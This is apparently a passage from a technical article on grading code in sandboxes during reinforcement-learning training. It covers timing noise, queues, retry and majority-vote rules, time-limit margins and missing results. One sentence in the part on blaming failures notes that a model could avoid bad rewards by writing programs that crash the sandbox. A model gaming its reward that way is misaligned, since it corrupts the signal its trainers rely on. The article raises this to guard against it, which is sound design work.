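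They tested the probe on 240 new sandboxes by declaring a wrong time limit and a wrong hash seed, and it caught both in all 240. It also found 116 readings, among 7,514 stored ones, in which one of the declared and actual memory limits was 16 GiB and the other was 8. A difference of this size can change verdicts. In another check, 22 tasks ran out of memory with 8 GiB and passed with 16.

To find out how often conditions affect grading, Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference patches, known correct repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They graded each patch twice under 16 combinations of settings. The settings included a cap of one processor or no cap, one core or all cores, and two memory limits.

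| Result | Reference patches |
|---|---|
| Same verdict under all conditions | 481 |
| Changed with network access | 11 |
| Changed with processor quota or core assignment | 4 |
| Failed consistently because of the task's image | 2 |
| Varied without a change in conditions | 2 |

The verdict on 15 patches (3%) changed with the test conditions, and network access caused most of those changes. Only four patches (less than 1%) depended on the processor settings. Timeouts did not necessarily cause those four changes, because restricting a sandbox to one core can also break a test written for several.

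Reference patches probably understate the risk for code written by a model in training, because that code may be less efficient and run closer to the time limit. Repository tests also have much longer time limits than contest problems. Amazon allows 1,800 seconds for a test suite, so a delay that would fail a contest program rarely changes the result there.

### Probing with known programs

To detect a slow machine, an operator has to run something on it and time it. Checking the settings isn't enough, because a sandbox can have the right cores, quota and memory limit while another workload on the same machine fills its cache.

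Chambon and colleagues considered sending a fixed set of programs with known durations to the service throughout training. If these programs took 10% longer than usual, the training software could correct the measured durations of the model's programs by the same factor. The researchers decided against this because a few known programs give a noisy estimate of the slowdown, while many use capacity that the model's programs need and may themselves slow the service.

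Their noise figures allow a rough estimate of how many probes would be too many. A single short run varies by about 9%. If the whole service slows down together, averaging 100 independent runs would reduce that to 0.9% and take little processor time. If only some machines are slow, each machine needs its own probes. Amazon's cluster had 378 processor machines in mid-October, and ten probes on each would measure each machine's speed to within about 3%. Those 3,780 runs would take about 10 minutes of processor time at 0.16 seconds per run, the average in Chambon and colleagues' measurements.

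In the earlier example, the tests for one update took 53 minutes of processor time, so probing after every update would add almost a fifth to the load. Probing every 50 updates would add less than half a percent. The bursts that Chambon and colleagues recorded lasted 70 to 290 updates, so the probes would have run during each one, though up to 50 updates might have used bad measurements first.

A mix of short, long and memory-heavy probe programs would cover more kinds of slowdown. A probe that only does arithmetic wouldn't reveal a crowded cache, and an extra 15 milliseconds of start-up delay would be hard to detect in one that always takes a second. Even with a good mix, correcting every program by one factor would be risky, because contention slows some programs more than others. Chambon and colleagues therefore see probes as a health check that can trigger a new calibration or a pause,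 rather than as a correction for each update.

### Waiting for a sandbox

The queue makes durations more reliable but delays the verdicts. Sandman limits how fast a training job can create sandboxes, because large bursts overwhelmed the cluster's shared services. In one test, a job requested 1,000 sandboxes at once and Sandman created 10 per second, so the median wait in the queue was 50 seconds. In a larger test, several client processes sent 10,000 requests at once. Half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all were usable after 308 seconds.

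Starting the sandbox also adds time. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares a single container, a hosted sandbox, Kubernetes containers and cloud virtual machines. For a minimal command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task also included copying a repository, applying a patch and running tests, virtual machines took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox, which was the fastest to start. The paper comes from Daytona, a company that provides sandboxes, so an independent comparison would be useful.

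Graviet and colleagues point out that one extra second per rollout adds 278 hours of machine time over a million rollouts. The added time would be much greater if a service started a new container for every contest test. Sandman took a median of 2.2 seconds to create a small sandbox without network protection. At that speed, creating a sandbox for each of the 36,000 test runs in an update, one after another, would take 22 hours, while the tests themselves take 53 minutes.

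Reusing sandboxes avoids most of this delay, but one program can leave something behind that affects the next. Yan and colleagues tested this by planting leftovers between gradings. They got 64 wrong outcomes in 787 gradings when they reset only the code repository, and none when they also checked and restored the installed packages, system files and running processes. The check took a median of 0.23 to 0.51 seconds across their studies, which is short for a repository task but several times as long as a typical contest test.

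A service can also start sandboxes before they are needed. In three pairs of training runs, this reduced the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But the runs that started sandboxes early reserved 2.46 times as much processor time in total, mostly for sandboxes that sat idle. After the first step, their training steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a confidence interval from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer, so it is uncertain whether starting sandboxes early speeds up training.

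In the runs that Yan and colleagues traced, waiting for a new grading sandbox took 4.5% to 6.8% of training time, and running one test suite took 8% to 11%. When they allowed only 32 grading sandboxes at a time and replaced them slowly, half of all gradings had to wait for a new one, and waiting rose to 13.3% of training time.

Sending programs to another machine also delays every call, but Chambon and colleagues' training runs with large tests were still faster on the service than in the local sandbox.

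### Paying for idle processors

Reserving full resources for each sandbox leaves much of the hardware unused. In a sample of 198 of Amazon's sandboxes, programs used 10.5% of the reserved processor time and 1.9% of the reserved memory. The sandboxes spent most of their time waiting for the model's next action. Memory reservations also keep processors idle. The machine mentioned earlier has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21.

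This waste costs little compared with the rest of a training run. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs that run and train the model. Packing twice as many sandboxes onto each machine would therefore save at most about 2% of the GPU cost, and it would bring back the contention that the reservations prevent.

Contest programs spend most of their short run time computing, so they would use more of the time reserved for them. But demand still comes in waves, and a service with enough cores for the largest wave leaves some idle the rest of the time. With fewer cores, the queue gets longer and the GPUs may have to wait for rewards. At the list prices Yan and colleagues use, a machine with eight GPUs costs $160.65 an hour and one with 96 processors costs $4.75, so a minute of idle time on the GPU machine costs as much as about 34 minutes on the other.

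## Rules for retries, margins and borderline results

Even on a separate execution service, some runs time out or return nothing, and the training software must still assign each one a reward. It can rerun the program, but whether that makes the verdict more accurate depends on why the run failed and which outcomes trigger a rerun.

### Slow program, failed sandbox or impatient caller

A run can end without an answer because the program exceeded its time limit, the sandbox failed, or the training software that requested the run stopped waiting. Only the first is evidence that the program is slow, but a system that records all three as timeouts gives them the same reward.

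The caller's deadline has to cover time in the queue, sandbox startup and every test. If each test has a ten-second limit, a caller that gives up after five minutes could reject a correct program that takes just under ten seconds on each of 35 tests.

The sandbox may also keep working after the caller stops waiting. In a stress test at Amazon, Yan and colleagues found at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents to use them, because abandoned requests still produced sandboxes while retries created new ones. These retries add load, which can cause more timeouts. Their service now cleans up after a caller stops waiting and sends each command only once, since a command that timed out may already have changed files.

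Blame is harder to assign when the program itself breaks the sandbox, for example by using up its memory. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model for industrial use, describes retrying only a fixed list of system failures, which occur before the model's program is involved, and counting all other execution failures against the program. This rule penalizes correct code that fails because of an infrastructure fault missing from the list. Forgiving every unexplained failure instead would let a model avoid bad rewards by writing programs that crash the sandbox.

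Developers of coding agents differ on which failures to exclude. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents inside existing agent software, counts execution timeouts among the failures unrelated to the model, but discards only tasks with explicit sandbox failures, such as HTTP errors. Du and colleagues exclude wall-clock timeouts from training but keep rollouts that reach a limit on turns or tokens. They excluded 2.4% to 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the agent software. Excluding timeouts avoids penalizing the model for slow machines, but it also means that an agent is never penalized for starting a command that runs for hours.

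### Retrying until the program passes

Suppose the sandbox reruns a program after each timeout and accepts the first pass. If each attempt times out with probability q, independently of the others, the program passes within k attempts with probability

1 − qᵏ

If a program times out on 90% of runs and is retried after each timeout, it passes within five attempts with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This rule is biased toward passing because it reruns timeouts but not passes.

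In the earlier example of one heavy test with a two-second limit and 5% errors, a correct program that takes 1.90 seconds passes a single run about 85% of the time. With up to five attempts, it almost always passes. But the extra attempts also raise the chance of passing from 17% to 61% for a program that takes 2.10 seconds, which is too slow. The running time at which a program has an even chance of passing rises from 2.00 to about 2.12 seconds, so allowing five attempts is like making the limit 6% longer.

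Raising the limit would use less processor time than retrying. Under the retry rule, the 1.90-second program runs about 1.2 times on average, from the formula (1 − qᵏ) / (1 − q), but an endless loop uses all five attempts. In the earlier example, endless loops add 60 minutes of processor time to an update, and five attempts at each would raise that to 300 minutes.

Accepting any pass is right in one case, when disturbances can only add time, as Chen and Revels assume, and the developers meant the limit for an idle machine. A program that is too slow can then never pass by luck, and the fastest of several runs is the best estimate of the program's undisturbed time.

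### Requiring more than one pass

A majority of several runs treats passes and timeouts alike. If p is the chance of passing one run, the chance of passing at least two of three is

3p² − 2p³

Another rule uses less compute. It accepts an initial pass but reruns a timeout twice, and overturns the timeout only if both reruns pass. If each run passes independently with probability p, the chance of passing under this rule is p + (1 − p)p². The table compares these rules under the same independence assumption.

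| Chance of passing one run | Any pass in five | Majority of three | Majority of five | Timeout overturned by two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99.99% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 17% | 61% | 8% | 4% | 19% |
| 10% | 41% | 3% | 1% | 11% |

A majority of three needs 2 + 2p(1 − p) runs on average if the sandbox stops once two runs agree. This at least doubles the compute used for testing, even for programs far from the limit. The two-pass rule reruns only timeouts and stops if the first rerun also times out, so it runs an endless loop twice instead of five times. It does not correct false passes, but it adds few new ones.

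The sandbox should apply any of these rules to each test separately rather than to the whole program. In the earlier example of ten 1.90-second tests with independent errors, a majority of three on each test raises the program's chance of passing from 21% to about 55%, and a majority of five raises it to 78%. The any-pass rule does less harm when a program has more heavy tests. With one test of 2.10 seconds, the slow program passes 61% of the time, but with ten it passes less than 1% of the time, because it has to pass every one.

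These figures are too optimistic if a machine stays slow for minutes, because the reruns may all time out. Rerunning on another machine, or after a wait, makes the runs more independent. But Chambon and colleagues advise against long waits when training continues in the meantime, because the model and the service's speed may both change before the verdict arrives.

### Rerunning only results near the limit

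Most verdicts don't need a second run. Under a two-second limit, ordinary timing variation won't change the verdict on a program that needs 0.1 seconds or one that needs a minute. The sandbox can rerun only the programs whose measured time is within, say, two standard deviations of the limit. If the standard deviation is 5% of the running time, that range is roughly 1.8 to 2.2 seconds.

Reruns have to include programs that finished just under the limit as well as those that ran just over it, because rerunning only the slower ones would repeat the bias of retrying timeouts. If the sandbox kills every program at exactly two seconds, a program that would have finished slightly late looks the same as an endless loop. The sandbox therefore has to let programs run somewhat longer, for example to 2.4 seconds, and apply the two-second limit to the recorded duration.

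The number of runs depends on how close the program is to the limit. If the sandbox averages n independent runs and the errors follow a bell curve, keeping the chance of a wrong verdict below 5% takes

n ≥ (1.645 × standard deviation / distance from the limit)²

Three runs are enough for a program that takes 1.90 seconds, but one that takes 1.95 seconds needs 11, and one that takes 1.98 seconds needs 67. A quiet machine with half the noise needs a quarter as many, so 17 runs would be enough for the 1.98-second program. Since real delays have a heavy tail, the median is safer than the average, but it needs about 50% more runs when the errors follow a bell curve.

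Running a program 67 times makes little sense when its runtime is 1% above or below the two-second limit, because the limit was not chosen that precisely. An engineer can cap the reruns at three or five and accept that a few verdicts will still depend on chance.

Rerunning borderline tests should take little extra compute. Interpolating between the LiveCodeBench scores that Chambon and colleagues report at different time limits suggests that about 0.5% of answers were correct programs whose slowest test took between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds. At that rate, an update with 1,024 programs would include around five of them. Running each one's slowest test three more times would add 15 runs to about 36,000. Some incorrect programs would also fall in this range, and a set with larger tests would have more borderline cases.

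No one has shown how much rerunning results near a boundary improves training. Chambon and colleagues list it among the ideas they had no time to try, along with adding a safety margin to the limits of noisy tests. If the rerun happens on a quiet machine but the limit was meant for a normally loaded one that is 5% slower, the engineer has to convert the quiet machine's durations before comparing them with the limit.

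### Margins and larger tests

A looser limit prevents false timeouts without any reruns, but it lets slower algorithms pass. The room for loosening it depends on the gap between the running time a of the slowest solution that should pass and the running time b of the fastest solution that should fail.

Suppose random errors can change a duration by a fraction e in either direction, and the machine may be up to s times slower or faster than planned. A limit that gets both solutions right exists only if

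b / a ≥ s² × (1 + e) / (1 − e)

With errors of up to 15% and a machine of known speed, b must be at least 1.35 times a. If the machine may also be 1.5 times slower or faster, the required ratio rises to 3.04. The default Kattis conditions guarantee a ratio of only 3, so no time limit works in every case for a problem that just meets them.

Larger tests can widen the gap between the intended solution and a slow one if the slow one uses a worse algorithm. If the intended algorithm takes linear time and the slow one takes quadratic time, doubling the input doubles the ratio of their running times, for example from 3 to 6.

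Tests can also be too large. For one problem, Chambon and colleagues generated correctness tests so heavy that only 12% of the solutions previously verified as correct still passed. They therefore removed correctness tests that cause excessive timeouts, with a threshold of 20%. They tolerate more timeouts in tests meant to measure speed, where it is useful for some correct solutions to time out and others to finish.

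A stricter reward can't replace tests that reveal differences in speed. Chambon and colleagues trained models with the same rewards on different sets of 1,000 problems. One reward was for ranking in the fastest 30% of human solutions. After training with it on problems whose tests had a wide range of running times, 16.1% of answers were correct and that fast. The share fell to 9.1% when each training problem's tests took similar amounts of time. With a reward based on a time limit, the share started lower and fell less, from 10.4% to 9.3%.

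Another kind of margin allows a few tests to time out. In some of their rewards, Chambon and colleagues accept a program if at most 10% of its speed tests exceed the limit. This is especially effective against rare stalls. In the earlier example of 100 tests and one stall in 1,000 runs, almost 10% of correct programs have at least one timeout, but only 0.5% have two or more. The tolerance is dangerous if only one or two tests are large enough to expose a slow algorithm, because a slow program could time out on those tests and still be accepted.

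### When no result arrives

Retrying a missing result is different from retrying a timeout. If the service loses results for reasons unrelated to the program, a new run has the same chance of passing as the lost run did. Systems differ in what they do when the retries also return no result.

#### Zero reward

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. If an execution fails, their software waits 60 seconds and tries again, up to five attempts in total. A sample that still has no result gets a reward of zero. They argue that this does not harm the update, because all samples in a group get the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero.

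The argument holds only if the whole group is lost. That can happen, because Wang and colleagues combine all the sandbox requests of a training step into one. If the service never responds, every program in the step gets zero and the model learns nothing from that step. But their training script prints results one at a time, and the version they publish has no separate time limit for each program, so a run that stops partway may return only some of the results.

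Suppose seven of a group's eight programs pass the same share of their tests and the eighth has no result. If the eighth is given a reward of zero, its advantage is −2.65, the same as that of the falsely timed-out program in the earlier example. The method divides by the standard deviation, so this value is the same whether the seven pass all their tests or only a tenth of them. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a group was missing only some of its results.

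*iCoder-27B* avoids this by marking such a program with −1, a value outside its reward range of 0 to 1, and leaving it out of the group's mean, standard deviation and loss. In the same example, the seven remaining programs have equal rewards, so each gets an advantage of zero. The developers added this rule after finding that their model was learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own errors.

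Zero scores also distort evaluations. Du and colleagues had scored validation tasks as zero when the agent software failed. Counting only the tasks that ran changed the results of four training runs by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. All four runs started from the same model, yet their scores before training differed by up to 2.4 points with the zeros included and by at most 0.8 without them.

#### Discarding the rollout

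Leaving out a rollout works well if failures are rare and each rollout has only one chance to fail. But a contest program may have a hundred tests, and a missing result on any of them would remove the rollout. If failures are independent, the share of rollouts lost is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the formula given earlier.

| Number of tests | 0.1% of results missing | 0.5% missing | 2% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
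| 20 | 2% lost | 10% lost | 33% lost |
| 80 | 8% lost | 33% lost | 80% lost |
| 150 | 14% lost | 53% lost | 95% lost |

Chambon and colleagues rejected this policy because it loses 80% of rollouts with 80 tests when each test has a 2% failure rate, and because it favors problems with few tests. At that failure rate, a rollout with 20 tests is about 14 times as likely to survive as one with 150.

Discarding can also favor wrong programs. If the sandbox stops at the first failed test, a wrong program that fails its third test runs only three tests, while a correct program runs all 80. If each test has a 2% chance of losing its result, 6% of these wrong programs are discarded, compared with 80% of correct ones. In a group with eight of each, about 1.6 correct programs and 7.5 wrong ones would remain on average.

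Retrying each missing test once would reduce the 80% loss to about 3%, but only if the second failure is independent of the first, which it usually isn't during a burst. Skipping the missing tests and grading the rest would keep every rollout, but a wrong program would pass if the skipped test was the only one that caught its bug.

Yan and colleagues also retry recognized infrastructure failures, but if there is still no verdict, they generate a new rollout, which keeps the group at full size. If correct programs end without a verdict more often than wrong ones, this introduces the same bias as discarding the rollouts.

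#### Running the test somewhere else

When a test returns no result, Chambon and colleagues first retry it on the execution service and then run it in the local sandbox on the training machines. They use the local result differently depending on the kind of test.

For a correctness test, they keep the local verdict but ignore the duration. The time limit is ten seconds, so a program that finishes locally in under a second would probably have passed on the service too. Counting the missing result as a timeout would fail the whole program. They estimate that, at a failure rate of 0.1% and 150 tests, doing so would put between 45,000 and 66,000 programs at risk over one training run.

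If a speed test succeeds in the local sandbox, they count it as a timeout and record a duration of ten seconds. The local sandbox often reports much shorter times than the service, so using its times could reward worse code. Suppose a model writes a program that uses too much memory, and the service correctly measures it as slow. The model then writes one that uses even more memory, and the service returns no result. If the local sandbox has more memory to spare and finishes quickly, the worse program would get the better speed score.

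This rule is deliberately unfair to some fast programs, but the penalty is limited. In the main experiments, a timeout on a speed test lowers a program's speed rank without making it incorrect. If a program would otherwise rank at 25% on each of 120 speed tests, one result converted to a timeout moves its average by about 0.6 percentage points, less than the service's ordinary noise. A burst that converted twelve results could still do harm, because it would move the average by 7.5 points, enough to drop the program out of the fastest 30%.

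### A procedure for setting the rules

The measurements below distinguish a time limit that is too tight from an overcrowded machine. The numbers are starting points, and no training experiment has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Record the cause.** For every test, store the duration, the CPU time and whether the program, the sandbox or the caller ended the run. Set the caller's deadline longer than the longest allowed run, including the queue.

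2. **Check the tests on a quiet machine.** Known-correct solutions should pass and known-slow ones should time out. Yan and colleagues make a similar check before training on repository tasks, where the reference patch has to pass twice and an empty patch has to fail twice. It cost 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task and exposed two tasks whose official tests accepted an empty patch. If a correct solution times out on the quiet machine, raise the limit. If a slow one passes, enlarge the tests.

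3. **Repeat the known-correct solutions at full load.** Mix them into real training traffic, or replay saved programs from an earlier run alongside them. The known solutions alone may be too light to reproduce the contention. Include programs the model wrote itself, in the language it uses, because polished reference solutions may run much further from the limit.

4. **Calculate the false-timeout rate.** Divide the number of programs that time out under load by the number that passed on the quiet machine. If none of 3,000 programs times out, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, provided the runs are independent. This takes about as much processor time as testing the programs of three training updates, or 2.6 hours in the earlier example. Spread the runs over several days, since 3,000 runs in one quiet hour would miss any bursts.

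5. **Look at which programs timed out.** If they were all close to the limit, use a looser limit with larger tests, or rerun borderline results on both sides. If programs far from the limit also timed out, look for stalls, full disks or overloaded machines. Until someone fixes the cause, rerun each timeout and overturn it only after two passes.

6. **Decide what to do with missing results.** Retry failures that occurred before the program started, preferably on another machine. If there is still no result, leave the program out of the group's statistics instead of giving it zero. Count these exclusions separately for each problem, and for correct and wrong programs where the verdict is known from a later rerun, to see whether they favor short test suites or wrong answers.

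7. **Measure again after changes.** Repeat the full-load test when the machines, the sandbox, the number of simultaneous runs or the limit changes. Repeat it during training as well, because a model that starts writing longer-running programs changes the load.
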